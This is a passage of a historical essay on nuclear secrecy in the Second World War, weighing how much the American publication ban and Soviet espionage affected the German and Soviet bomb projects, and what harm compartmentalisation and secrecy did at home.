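The carbon figure explains even less in light of the German project's wider history. Army Ordnance had taken charge of uranium research at the start of the war. By the winter of 1941–42, the German advance had stalled outside Moscow and the United States had joined the war. The army was now willing to support the work only if it was certain to produce something useful in the foreseeable future. After the February review, it returned the project to civilian control. Research on heavy-water reactors continued, but on a small scale.

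The historian Mark Walker studied the German project's secret reports after their declassification. *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) summarises his view that a new weapon had low priority while Germany seemed to be winning, and that once the war turned, the army needed projects that would produce results quickly. Walker rejects the idea that one mistaken experiment decided the project's fate. Popp and colleagues disagree sharply with him about whether the scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had, but they agree that the German state never started a large-scale bomb programme. They cite an estimate that the whole wartime nuclear effort cost 10 million marks, compared with about 2 billion for the V-2 rocket.

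Popp and colleagues also argue that the German physicists never understood how an atomic bomb would work as well as Frisch and Peierls did in their 1940 memorandum, and that nobody in authority asked the Germans for such an analysis. If so, Frisch and Peierls may have kept a more valuable secret from Germany than Fermi did, and Breit's committee played no part in keeping it.

The evidence therefore suggests only that publishing the work on carbon would have strengthened the case for graphite inside the German project and might have led somebody to look for purer material. It would not have supplied the coke, money or political commitment that Germany was short of.

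### What rivals found in print, and what they missed

Breit's committee could do nothing about papers already published. Rivals did not always read them, as with the Soviet work on moderators. Ord thinks rivals also overlooked McMillan and Abelson's letter on neptunium, the paper that caused the protest.

This seems right for the Soviet Union. According to Ord, Soviet physicists learned of plutonium and its use in a bomb through espionage in 1943, and only then went back and read the letter, three years after it appeared.

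Germany is a harder case. On 17 July 1940, a month after the date of the Berkeley letter, the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker completed a report on the possibility of getting energy from uranium-238. Walker (2005) writes in *Eine Waffenschmiede?* that Weizsäcker argued uranium-238 in a reactor would turn step by step into element 94, a powerful nuclear explosive that chemists could separate from the uranium. This is essentially Turner's idea, and the report's title is close to that of Turner's withheld paper, *Atomic Energy from U238*.

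Walker says that von Weizsäcker built on information in scientific publications, but does not name the Berkeley letter as one of them. Von Weizsäcker may have read it within weeks, or he may have worked the idea out from earlier papers, as Turner had in May. Either way, Ord's remark does not show that Germany remained unaware of plutonium after the letter was published. German physicists had isolated neptunium by May 1941, but they could not find plutonium because they had no neutron source strong enough to make detectable amounts.

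This also limits what withholding Turner's paper could have achieved. Turner sent it to Szilard in late May, and von Weizsäcker finished his report about seven weeks later. The paper would have had to be printed and the American journal carried to wartime Berlin, so it might not have arrived before the German report was finished.

### What the silence gave away

Withholding papers also left a gap that an attentive reader could notice. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov had discovered, with Konstantin Petrzhak, that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being struck by a neutron. In 1942 he was a lieutenant in the Red Army. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short anniversary note, recounts that he came across some recent foreign journals and found that they no longer carried articles on nuclear subjects. He concluded that Western scientists were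 working on nuclear weapons and that their governments had classified the research. He wrote to Stalin and urged him to restart Soviet work and build a bomb.

The Soviet realisation is better dated to 1942 than to 1940, the year Ord gives. American papers began to disappear in the summer of 1940, so anyone reading the journals that year would have seen a gap of a few months at most. It would also have been premature to conclude that the Americans had a serious programme, since Smyth records that as late as November 1941 their government had approved only sixteen uranium projects, at a total cost of about $300,000. By 1942 the silence had lasted two years and did conceal a serious programme. Ord's date fits the year when the names began to vanish, but Flerov's letter is direct evidence of when a Soviet physicist drew the inference and acted on it.

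There is one hint of an earlier suspicion. The bookseller JF Ptak Science Books quotes the Soviet physicist Igor Golovin from Herbert York's book *The Advisers*. Golovin recalled that the complete lack of American response to Flerov and Petrzhak's discovery helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb. But the quoted remark gives no date, and the Soviets would have needed time to notice the lack of response.

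Stalin had other reasons to act besides Flerov's letter. The Wilson Center, an American research institute that publishes translated Soviet documents, says that he started a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943, prompted by both his own scientists and intelligence reports on the British and American work. The army recalled Flerov from the front in 1943, once the intelligence had confirmed his suspicion.

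Breit's subcommittee could hardly have kept a reader in Moscow from noticing the missing names. It was willing to print harmless papers, but Smyth notes that war work soon absorbed most American physicists, and the number of papers reaching the committee fell almost to nothing. Names would have been missing even if the committee had never rejected a paper. To hide the gap, the physicists would have had to keep producing ordinary research they no longer had time to do.

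### How much delay the censorship bought

The censorship affected Germany and the Soviet Union very differently. The table compares three of the withheld findings with what each country already had, using Ord's account for the Soviet side.

| Withheld finding | Germany | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Szilard's reactor calculations, February 1940 | Heisenberg had his own theory of the reactor by the same month | Physicists thought until 1943 that a reactor needed enriched uranium |
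| Carbon absorbs few neutrons, spring 1940 | Heisenberg had the same value from theory; Bothe and Jensen measured too high a value in January 1941 | Physicists measured carbon correctly and published the result in 1940 |
| A reactor will make plutonium, May 1940 | Von Weizsäcker had the idea by July 1940 | Physicists learned of it through espionage in 1943 |

Szilard was trying to keep the bomb from Germany, but secrecy about plutonium may have delayed the Soviet Union more. Even there, the size of the effect is uncertain, because Soviet physicists had overlooked McMillan and Abelson's Berkeley letter and might have overlooked Turner's paper too. Turner, however, explained the connection with atomic energy, which McMillan and Abelson had not done.

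The arrangement of uranium in a reactor may have been a more useful secret than the carbon figure. In July 1939 Szilard worked out that lumps of uranium spaced in a lattice through the moderator would waste fewer neutrons than an even mixture of the two. The Soviets considered only even mixtures, so they thought natural uranium would not work. They found the lattice in 1943, almost immediately after learning that the Americans and British were building reactors with natural uranium. The Germans mostly used layers and first tried a lattice in February 1945. It brought them very close to a chain reaction a few weeks before Allied troops arrived.

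The best argument that the censorship mattered in Germany rests on its timing. Popp and colleagues think that Germany might have made a few plutonium bombs, with only a minor chance of success, if it had started a coordinated and aggressive programme by about the middle of 1940. Without the censorship, American journals could have carried Szilard's calculations, Fermi's measurement and Turner's argument at about that time. German physicists had most of these ideas themselves, but they did not persuade their government to spend heavily on them. Officials probably would not have listened more closely even if they had seen well-known physicists in America reach the same conclusions, since in mid-1940 Germany was winning and expected a short war. But they might have, much as American officials took the bomb seriously only after the British MAUD report. Even a small reduction in the chance of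 a German bomb mattered a great deal, and the main harm to the physicists was delayed credit for a few papers.

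## How much did espionage speed up the Soviet bomb?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, a little over four years after the first American test. The bomb was a near copy of the American plutonium bomb. American journals had withheld research on plutonium since 1940, but several people inside the British and American projects passed information about it to the Soviet Union. The historians who have studied the question estimate that the spies saved the Soviet Union three years or less, and one of them doubts that they saved any time at all.

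### What reached Moscow, and when

Soviet physicists were well prepared to use stolen information. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet project, describes Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton's work on chain reactions between 1939 and 1941. They calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of fissile material, not tons, in a paper that was still unpublished when Germany invaded. They relied heavily on an article that Rudolf Peierls had published in Britain, which was also the basis for his secret memorandum with Frisch. Peierls wrote in his memoirs that he had wondered whether to publish the article.

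The table follows Holloway and Ord, who differ by a month on when the first important document reached Moscow.

| Date | What spies supplied | What Soviet scientists did themselves | What material they had |
|---|---|---|---|
| September or October 1941 | A summary of the British MAUD report | Most nuclear work had stopped in June, when Germany invaded | Some known deposits in Central Asia, but no developed mines |
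| 1942 | News that Britain, the United States and Germany were all working on a bomb | Abram Ioffe drafted an order to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible, and Stalin signed it on 28 September | No change |
| Early 1943 | Reactors can run on natural uranium and make plutonium for a bomb | Igor Kurchatov took charge of about 20 scientists | Small amounts of uranium from American wartime aid |
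| Late 1944 to July 1945 | Properties of plutonium, the idea of implosion, and a forecast that the Americans would test a bomb in July | Laboratory research; in May 1945 Kurchatov asked for 400 more staff | About 100 tons of uranium oxide, which a Soviet mission found in defeated Germany |
| August to October 1945 | Detailed descriptions of the implosion bomb | Stalin ordered a crash programme on 20 August | The German oxide, with no secure supply beyond it |
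| 1946 | Nothing on Ord's list of major items | Khariton's weapons laboratory opened in the spring, and the first experimental reactor started in December | Large new deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany |
| 1947 to mid-1949 | An early American idea for a hydrogen bomb (1948) | The project missed its first target date, 1947, and lost a year when its first plutonium reactor had to close | Ore, most of it from Eastern Europe |
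| 29 August 1949 | Nothing new | First test, of a plutonium bomb | Enough plutonium for a bomb, but no highly enriched uranium until 1951 |

Soviet officials did nothing with the MAUD summary for about a year. German troops were advancing on Moscow, and a weapon that was two or three years away could not help stop them. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police and foreign intelligence, also suspected a trap because the material from his British agents seemed too good. When Kurchatov read the report in the autumn of 1942, he judged that very good physicists had written it and that a bomb was much more feasible than his colleagues had thought. Flerov wrote his letter to Stalin earlier that year without having seen any of this intelligence.

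According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Stalin, Beria and the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, were well informed about the Manhattan Project but still saw no need to speed up their own project in 1945, even with the first American test about to take place. Holloway calculates that the whole Soviet project employed about 1,000 people, perhaps fewer, at the start of that year. Four years of excellent intelligence had not persuaded Stalin to give it the highest priority, but he did so two weeks after Hiroshima.

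### The spies

The Soviets' first big success came from John Cairncross, a British minister's private secretary with access to secret war files. Ord presumes they recruited him while he was at Cambridge. He passed them 5,832 documents, only some about atomic energy.

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain from the Nazis. He joined the British project in May 1941 and worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, from August 1944 to August 1946. He was probably the source who told Moscow about natural-uranium reactors and plutonium in 1943, and he later supplied a very detailed description of the implosion bomb. He signed a confession in London in January 1950 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025).

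Theodore Hall, a Los Alamos physicist, was 19 when he offered his services to the Soviet Union in 1944. He also described the implosion bomb. Ord's dates are not quite consistent here, since he says Hall gave a detailed description in October 1944 but lists implosion as news to Moscow the following March. David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, passed on details of the parts he worked on. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist in Canada, supplied documents and small samples of uranium, and his exposure in 1946 came at a bad time for talks on international control. George Koval, an American whom the Soviets had recruited while he lived in the Soviet Union, worked as a radiation officer at Oak Ridge, the uranium enrichment site in Tennessee.

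Most of the spies acted out of conviction. Soviet recruiters rarely offered physicists money, and found that appeals to "the good of the world" worked better. Fuchs later accepted payment, which he said was to prove his loyalty. Hall told his Soviet contact that the USSR should not face blackmail at a peace conference, and fifty years later he still defended himself by citing the balance of power. The Soviet Union was also an ally until the war ended. Its officials called the stolen papers "Super Lend-Lease", after the programme under which the United States openly sent the USSR weapons, factories and industrial plans. They flew the stolen papers and the Lend-Lease cargo out through the same airfield.

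Soviet spies obtained a very large volume of material. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a reader's account of Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, quotes a September 1944 letter in which Kurchatov told Beria that he was reviewing about 3,000 new pages. After the war Yakov Terletsky, a physicist who joined the secret police department that handled the material, found about 10,000 pages in its safes. Most were American reports, on subjects from basic measurements to reactors and isotope separation. A collection that large can convey much practical engineering as well as a few key ideas.

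Some older lists of spies need correcting. Ord, drawing on Rhodes's 1995 book, includes "Perseus", an unidentified physicist who supposedly handed over 237 summaries of secret American research in the spring of 1943. The historian John Earl Haynes, who has since worked with notes from the KGB's archives, gives an account that makes such a person unlikely. In an interview for Voices of the Manhattan Project, he says that the KGB failed to recruit any of the Americans whom Moscow first named, and that for a couple of years it learned about the Manhattan Project mainly from Britain. The summaries may still be genuine, since American papers could have reached Moscow by some other route.

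Other spies were not publicly identified until decades later. In 1994 the Federation of American Scientists published a guess that perhaps ten Western scientists who had spied for Moscow were still unknown. In 1995 the US government released decrypted Soviet cables that exposed Hall. *Project SOLO and Seborers*, by Haynes and Harvey Klehr, added Oscar Seborer, whose story was in a few dozen of the tens of thousands of pages that the FBI released in 2011. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports an associate's claim that Seborer handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb". This is hearsay, and too vague to show whether Moscow learned anything from him that Fuchs and Hall had not already supplied.

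### Uranium was harder to get than information

In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would find the uranium for a bomb. The American plutonium programme used about 500 tonnes of natural uranium. According to the shipping lists in *Notes on Dark Sun*, American wartime aid had brought the Soviets about 1,400 pounds of uranium compounds and one kilogram of uranium metal, which the Americans deliberately sent in impure form.

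In 1945 Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, went to Germany with a Soviet search party and found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a town called Neustadt. Khariton later said that Kurchatov thought the find had brought the first Soviet reactor forward by a year. This is one man's estimate, reported secondhand, but it suggests that a single store of uranium may have saved as much time as all the espionage did by the lower estimates.

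The Americans and British were trying to prevent such finds. American troops removed about 1,000 tons of oxide from an area due to become part of the Soviet zone. *On Soviet Nuclear Scent*, an article on the CIA's website, describes how the two allies seized German scientists and materials ahead of the Soviet advance, and bombed the Auer Company's uranium plant because it too lay in the future Soviet zone. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium.

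His advantage didn't last, because uranium is common in low-grade ore and few people had looked for it before. In 1946 Soviet prospectors found large deposits in the Erzgebirge mountains of eastern Germany. Holloway cites official figures for 1951 that put more than 600,000 people on the Soviet project, including about 200,000 mining uranium in Eastern Europe and over 100,000 prospecting and mining at home. Roughly half the workforce was therefore finding and mining ore, work that stolen documents could not replace.

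### The Smyth Report

The Soviet Union got some of its most useful information from the American government itself. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the government published an official history of the Manhattan Project that Henry Smyth, the chairman of Princeton's physics department, had been working on since 1944.

Two groups wanted the Smyth Report published for opposite reasons, according to Wellerstein's *The Smyth Report* (2017). Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the senior science administrators who proposed it, thought the public needed some basic facts to decide what to do about atomic energy. Smyth did not expect the average citizen to follow the physics, so his preface addresses engineers and scientists, who could explain it to everyone else.

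Groves wanted to publish the report to limit leaks. Around 500,000 people had worked on the project, and many were about to go home and talk. He expected thousands of small disclosures to destroy secrecy unless people were told what they could say. After publication, they could discuss anything in the report, but disclosing anything more could lead to prosecution under the Espionage Act. Groves also asked Smyth to name more of the scientists, because he feared that those who felt overlooked would reveal secrets while claiming credit. The British disliked the plan, and some American critics warned that it would help the Soviet Union. President Truman made the final decision.

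Groves, Smyth and the physicist Richard Tolman drew up rules for what the report could include. Information had to be known already, fairly obvious, or of "no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs". Basic nuclear physics easily met these rules. Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, shows from Smyth's letters that the censors removed implosion, nearly all the other work on designing the bomb, the metallurgy and much of the chemistry. Smyth had already left out most of the numerical constants. He gave two paragraphs to Hanford, the plutonium production site in Washington State, which had used about a fifth of the project's resources.

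These cuts gave readers the impression that physicists had built the bomb almost alone, and chemists and metallurgists sent Smyth angry letters about it for years. *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*, an article in Princeton Alumni Weekly, goes further and presents the report as misinformation. The physicist Frank von Hippel objected in a letter to the magazine, *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*, that Groves had stated in his foreword that the report contained only what security allowed. Von Hippel is right that nobody hid that material had been left out, but a reader could still come away with a poor idea of which parts of the work were difficult.

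The outline that Groves released may have been more valuable than the details he kept secret. Michael Gordin argues in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009) that the critics were more right than wrong about this. A Soviet planner could learn from the Smyth Report how large the American effort had been, which methods of making fissile material had worked and, from what Smyth left out, which had probably failed. Gordin describes engineers using the report as a guide to isotope separation, a checklist of problems and a textbook.

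Ord thinks the Soviets gained relatively little from the Smyth Report, because their spies had already told them most of what it contained. That fairly describes Kurchatov's position, but few of his colleagues had access to the intelligence. He could not reveal that it existed, so he passed it on by suggesting promising lines of research at meetings and seminars, and gained a reputation for remarkable intuition. Thousands of newly recruited engineers could never have been shown the files in Beria's safes, but anyone could give them a published book. A Moscow publisher of railway literature brought out the Russian translation, *Atomnaia energiia dlia voennykh tselei* (1946). It circulated so widely that Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn got hold of a copy for two nights in a labour camp and later lectured on it to his cellmates, as he recalls in *The Gulag Archipelago*.

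The Russian translators also restored a sentence that the Americans had removed from the report. It concerned poisoning, in which some of the products of fission absorb neutrons and can slow or stop a reactor. In the first version of the report, of which the army printed about 1,000 copies, the sentence says that an unforeseen effect of this kind very nearly prevented the Hanford reactors from working. It is missing from the edition that Princeton University Press published in September 1945, which was the translators' main source.

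The American physicist Arnold Kramish noticed this in 1948 and concluded that at least one Soviet specialist had compared the two versions very closely. Anyone who compared them would have seen which problem the Americans most regretted mentioning. Ord believes that the deletion alerted the Soviets to how important poisoning was. The translation is good evidence that they noticed the change, but it doesn't show whether their reactor designers learned anything from the change or had already read about the problem in stolen reports. The sentence also seems to have survived in the British edition of 1945, so the American and British censors were not consistent.

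### Why the answer depends on the slowest step

A country needs fissile material and a working design to build a bomb. If it works on both at once, it has to wait for whichever takes longer.

Suppose a country needs 48 months to produce the material for a bomb and 30 months to design it, and does both at once. The bomb will be ready after 48 months. If a spy supplies a design that saves 14 months of work, the bomb still takes 48 months, because the material isn't ready any sooner. But if the spy reports a different way to produce the material that takes only 36 months, the country gets its bomb a year earlier.

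The stolen design can become valuable later. If the new route took only 24 months, the country would have to wait for its designers, who need 30, so the stolen design would bring forward the bomb's completion by another six months.

A design that is known to work also reduces the risk of delay. Suppose the designers have a 70 per cent chance of finishing in 30 months and a 30 per cent chance of needing 60. With the original 48-month route to the material, the average wait is 0.7 × 48 + 0.3 × 60, or 51.6 months. With the stolen design, it is 48 months. The stolen design saves less than four months on average, but it also removes a 30 per cent chance of waiting an extra year.

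A shortage of nuclear material was the main thing holding back the Soviet project. It had detailed descriptions of the bomb by October 1945, but it could not start even an experimental reactor until December 1946, and then it lost a year to problems with its first plutonium reactor. Kurchatov's original target of 1947 slipped more than once. This suggests that the stolen design, the spies' most famous contribution, sped up the bomb less than people usually assume.

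The example is too simple in treating the design and the material as separate jobs, because Soviet physicists needed some plutonium before they could find out which design would work. Plutonium nuclei sometimes split on their own, which rules out the simpler type of bomb, in which a gun fires one piece of fissile material into another. Holloway says that this was completely new to the Soviets when their spies reported it, because they had no plutonium of their own to study. Without the report, they might have discovered the problem, and started serious work on implosion, only after their reactors were running.

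### Three estimates

In November 1950, months after Fuchs confessed, Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told an interviewer that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years (newspaper report, *GREAT HELP GIVEN RUSSIA BY BRITISH SPY*). Dean had no access to the Soviet side of the story. Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Rhodes, in *Dark Sun* (1995), and Gordin knew far more about it.

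| Historian | Estimate | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Holloway | Without intelligence, a Soviet bomb by 1951 or 1952, so two to three years were saved | Soviet physics, radiochemistry and engineering were strong enough to succeed alone, but more slowly |
| Rhodes | About two years saved | Spies revealed the plutonium route in March 1943; otherwise the Soviets would have learned of it in August 1945 |
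| Gordin | Perhaps no time saved, but much uncertainty removed | Soviet scientists had to check, recheck and adapt everything the spies supplied |

Rhodes is right to concentrate on the route to fissile material, where saving time was most likely to affect the date of the bomb. Spies gave the Soviets the news about plutonium in March 1943, 29 months before they could have read it in the Smyth Report, but they could not use all of that time. For most of it, Kurchatov had a small laboratory, very little uranium and a government with other priorities, so his team could work out the theory of a reactor but not build one. The early news probably saved months of preparation after Hiroshima, but it is hard to see how it saved two years by itself.

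The way Kurchatov worked supports Gordin's argument. *Notes on Dark Sun* quotes a story that circulated among Soviet physicists, in which theorists brought him their new formulas and he silently compared them with papers from his safe. If they did not match, he told the theorists to go away and try again. In this story, the theorists did all the work themselves, and Kurchatov used the stolen papers only to check it.

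Beria's scientists expected severe punishment if they failed, so they had good reason to copy a bomb that had already worked, particularly since both Fuchs and Hall had described it. Beria doubted his scientists as well as his spies. When the first reactor started, he asked how he could be sure that it was running. After the 1949 test, he drove over to a physicist who had watched the American tests of 1946 and asked whether this explosion had looked the same.

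Even so, Gordin probably goes too far in suggesting that they may have saved no time. Checking a design is usually quicker than inventing one, because the checkers do not have to explore the alternatives. Khariton, who ran the weapons laboratory, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose to copy the American bomb because they were under pressure to finish quickly.

Holloway's estimate is a historian's judgement, not a calculation, but the sequence of events gives it some support. Los Alamos reorganised around implosion in mid-1944 and needed about a year from then to test a bomb, with some of the best physicists in the world and much earlier work to build on. If Soviet designers had discovered the problem with plutonium only when their own reactors had made enough of it, they would have needed at least as long, which points to a bomb in 1950 or later. They could also have waited to build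 the simpler gun-type bomb, which Holloway says they would have built first if they had had highly enriched uranium. They had none until 1951, and might have had to wait longer without the stolen reports on enrichment.

Both routes suggest that espionage saved the Soviet Union at least a year, and quite possibly two. Having the bomb sooner could have affected the start of the Korean War. Stalin had earlier refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South, but agreed to it in 1950. *Spies* (2009), by Haynes, Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev, attributes his change of mind partly to his belief that the Soviet bomb would deter the United States from intervening.

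## What harm did nuclear secrecy do?

The secrecy that failed to stop Fuchs harmed the people who kept to it. Groves relied mainly on compartmentalisation, giving each worker only the information their task required. This worked to some extent, because a spy who knows one part of a project can betray only that part. Greenglass, the machinist, passed on details of the parts he worked on, while Fuchs could describe the whole bomb. But an honest worker who knows only one part can make mistakes that a better-informed colleague would catch.

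Some of these harms came from how officials ran the system, and better management could have prevented them while still keeping the same information from Germany and the Soviet Union. Other harms would have followed from secrecy however well officials ran it.

### Uranium at Oak Ridge

Most people at Oak Ridge did not know what the uranium was for. It was codenamed "Tuballoy", and William Wilcox, a chemist who arrived in October 1943, worked with it under threat of imprisonment, according to the Nuclear Museum's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2006)*. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled long afterwards, in *Los Alamos From Below*, that senior staff knew they were separating isotopes but not how the bomb worked or how powerful it would be.

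According to Feynman, Los Alamos found the danger by accident. Oak Ridge kept making mistakes in measuring the uranium-235 in its samples, and Emilio Segrè, who led a research group at Los Alamos, insisted on going to see why. The Army objected, because its policy was to keep all of Los Alamos's information in one place. At Oak Ridge, Segrè saw workers wheeling along a tank of uranium dissolved in water. He asked whether they planned to handle the enriched uranium the same way, and they said they saw no reason not to.

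The Army knew that a bomb needed about 20 kilograms of uranium-235, and thought the plant would never hold that much. But water slows neutrons, as the moderator does in a reactor, and Feynman said a chain reaction in water might need only a hundredth as much. The radiation from such a reaction could have killed everyone nearby, even though it would not have exploded like a bomb.

Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had two groups calculate how much uranium could safely collect in one place. Feynman's group worked on dry powder in boxes and the other on solutions. Feynman then went to Oak Ridge and found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed a large stack of boxes in one room, but not the boxes on the other side of the same wall. The simple remedies were to add cadmium to the solutions to absorb neutrons and to space the boxes further apart.

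A colonel wanted Feynman to hand over these safety rules without explaining the physics behind them. Feynman replied that people could not follow the rules unless they understood them, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the safety of the Oak Ridge plant unless he could explain the physics. The colonel agreed. Oak Ridge then set up groups to make their own calculations, and its engineers began redesigning the plant. In late 1945 another group started working out safe limits for the gaseous diffusion equipment, according to Y-12 National Security Complex's *Oak Ridge Critical Experiment Facility (Building 9213)*.

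Segrè (1993), in *A Mind Always in Motion*, remembers the trip differently. He says Oppenheimer sent him and a colleague, Richard Dodson, because nobody had checked for this danger, and that they found and corrected several dangerous spots. He doesn't mention faulty measurements or Feynman. Both men were recalling events decades later, but they agree about the cause. Segrè writes that the local chemists had not considered the danger because of compartmentalisation, and that stretching the secrecy rules was better than risking a nuclear disaster. Feynman's claim that the plant would otherwise have blown up is probably too strong. By his own account, it was producing only tiny amounts of uranium-235 at the time, so most of the danger was still to come.

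The Army had some reason to worry about what people at Oak Ridge knew. George Koval, the Soviet spy there, was a radiation officer, a job that would require safety information. But the Army was keeping from its own chemists a crucial fact that any German or Soviet physicist could look up. Physicists had discussed in print since 1939 why slow neutrons split uranium so readily. The exact quantities were more sensitive, but the Army could have given the plant safe limits without describing the bomb. Haste also played a part. According to the Nuclear Museum, the head of the project's medical section described medicine as secondary to "winning the present war".

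Compartmentalisation also slowed work down. At Los Alamos, Feynman took over a group of young soldiers who ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They had finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them what the work was for, they finished nine in the next three months, inventing better methods and working through the night. Learning the purpose of the work doesn't account for all of this ninefold speedup, because the group also got a new manager. Feynman's predecessor had become so absorbed in playing with the machines that he had stopped supervising anyone.

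The classified documents were poorly protected. After the war, the official who decided which papers to declassify kept copies of everything in the Los Alamos library. He stored them in nine filing cabinets, all with the same combination. Feynman guessed that it was the first digits of the mathematical constant *e*.

Forty years later, Soviet reactor designers knew about a flaw that operators had not been warned about. The RBMK, the type of reactor at Chernobyl, had control rods with graphite tips, and pushing them in to stop the reactor could briefly speed it up. The designers' institute described the effect in a letter of February 1984, translated on the website Forgotten Chernobyl. The letter identifies the two organisations involved only by post-box numbers, as was usual for secret Soviet facilities. Anatoly Dyatlov, who supervised the fatal test in April 1986, wrote in Nuclear Engineering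 International that the reactor's documentation did not mention the problem. He had an obvious interest in blaming the designers, but the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, also criticises poor communication between designers, operators and regulators. The operators broke procedures too, as World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events* points out. Secrecy might have protected the industry's reputation abroad, but the operators needed to know about the flaw.

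### A forecast that nobody could check

Groves also controlled much of what American leaders knew about the bomb. In early 1946, President Truman believed that the American monopoly would last a long time, though it lasted only four years. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces his belief directly to Groves.

Groves based his forecast mainly on control of uranium ore. In September 1944 he predicted that the United States could control 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war, through an organisation called the Combined Development Trust. He considered the Trust's buying programme a state secret, so he did not share his main evidence with people who doubted the forecast.

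Bush, Conant and Szilard thought that the Soviet Union could get high-grade ore and build a bomb fairly quickly. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the project's secrecy rules stifled them in late 1944 and early 1945 by dividing information into separate compartments. Groves could win an argument by pointing out how much his opponents did not know. He also accused some of them, including Szilard, of carelessness with secrets or even treason. The public trusted his predictions because he was the person most likely to know the secret facts.

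His access to secrets did not make him a good judge of this question. The forecast depended on how much undiscovered uranium lay in Soviet-controlled territory, which nobody in Washington knew. Geologists could have told him how little anyone had looked for it, but he would have had to show them his reasoning.

Groves had good grounds for hiding the ore programme from Moscow. Had Soviet leaders known how much the Americans relied on it, they might have started serious prospecting sooner. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* adds that controlling ore and controlling information supported each other. The Soviet Union had enough low-grade ore to make plutonium, but separating uranium-235 from it would have been slower and more expensive. Spies therefore made Western control of uranium less effective when they revealed the plutonium route. This is a strong argument for guarding both kinds of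 secret against the Soviet Union, but it does not explain why Bush and Conant, who had helped to launch the project, could not challenge Groves's forecast on equal terms. The same paper argues that the project's leaders cared more about avoiding political oversight at home than about preventing espionage. If so, some of the secrecy served those leaders more than the country.

### Bombs that did not exist

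Military planners were also poorly informed about American weapons. In January 1946 the Joint War Plans Committee drew up a plan for attacking 17 Soviet cities that called for 196 atomic bombs, half of them in reserve. Even at the end of that year, the United States had only about seven bombs according to Zaidi and Dafoe, or nine according to official figures released much later. By either count, the planners wanted more than twenty times as many bombs as the country had.

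The requirement for 196 bombs does not by itself prove that planners thought that many were available, since planners may reasonably ask for weapons that nobody has built yet. But other evidence shows that they drew up plans in 1945, 1946 and 1947 with little idea of how many bombs the country had or whether it could deliver them. None of the bases from which they meant to launch the January 1946 attack had the pits needed to load atomic bombs into aircraft. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, formally complained that Groves was denying them intelligence.

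The best case for hiding the number of American atomic bombs is that it was so small. In 1946, a Soviet leader who knew that the United States had seven bombs would have had much less to fear from it, so secrecy made a weak arsenal look strong. The United States could have kept the number from Moscow and still told the American officers who would have had to use the bombs. Telling them would have slightly raised the risk of a leak, but a war plan based on bombs that did not exist could have been disastrous if anyone had tried to carry it out.

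Ordinary Americans had even less information. In October 1947 about 60 per cent of those surveyed thought that the Soviet Union was already making atomic bombs "in quantity", nearly two years before its first test. Groves had made the opposite mistake, expecting the Soviet Union to take longer than it did. More information would not have let citizens correct every mistake, but secrecy left them little evidence for judging official claims and made it easier for spy scandals to frighten them.

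### Racing a project that had slowed down

Many of the scientists who built the American bomb joined the project to beat Hitler to it. Someone who worked on the Chicago reactor recalled, in Time's *What the Physicist Saw*, that "we were really running frightened of the Germans". Segrè, whose mother the Nazis had captured in Rome in October 1943, thought of Hitler as the main justification for the work.

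But Germany had scaled its project back in 1942, just as the American one was becoming a huge industrial effort. Some critics conclude that the Allied scientists were wrong to think they were in a race, and that the main result of their work was to bring nuclear weapons into the world sooner, perhaps by a decade. They argue that no peacetime government would have spent so much so quickly. The figure of a decade is a guess. By 1941 British scientists already thought a bomb could be ready within a few years, and governments would have remembered this after the war. Still, the first bomb would very probably have come later without the fear of a German one.

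Whether the scientists made an avoidable mistake depends on what they could have known, which in 1942 was very little. Germany kept its project secret too, and Hahn and Strassmann had discovered fission in Berlin. A decision not to build something is hard to detect, because it leaves no factories to photograph and few orders to intercept. Even a spy who reported the decision could not have guaranteed that Germany would stick to it. Given what a German bomb would have meant, the Allies were right to prepare for one.

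The Allies were still trying to learn about the German project in June 1944, when the first of their troops to enter Rome had orders to find Edoardo Amaldi and other Italian physicists and ask about it. That November an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The leaders of the Manhattan Project then had good evidence that they were not in a race, about eight months before they tested their own weapon.

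The scientist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because he had heard from a British colleague that there was no German bomb to deter. The authorities insisted that he keep his reasons from his colleagues, which prevented a debate that might have persuaded others to leave.

Ending the secrecy about Germany in November 1944 might have started the argument about the bomb six months sooner, but it probably would not have persuaded many scientists to stop work, and the people who had to decide already knew the facts. By May 1945 everyone at Los Alamos knew that Germany had surrendered. Segrè remembers thinking "We have been too late", and says that doubts about the bomb then came up in many private conversations, but the work continued. There was still a war with Japan to finish, and the scientists had spent two years on a weapon that was almost ready.

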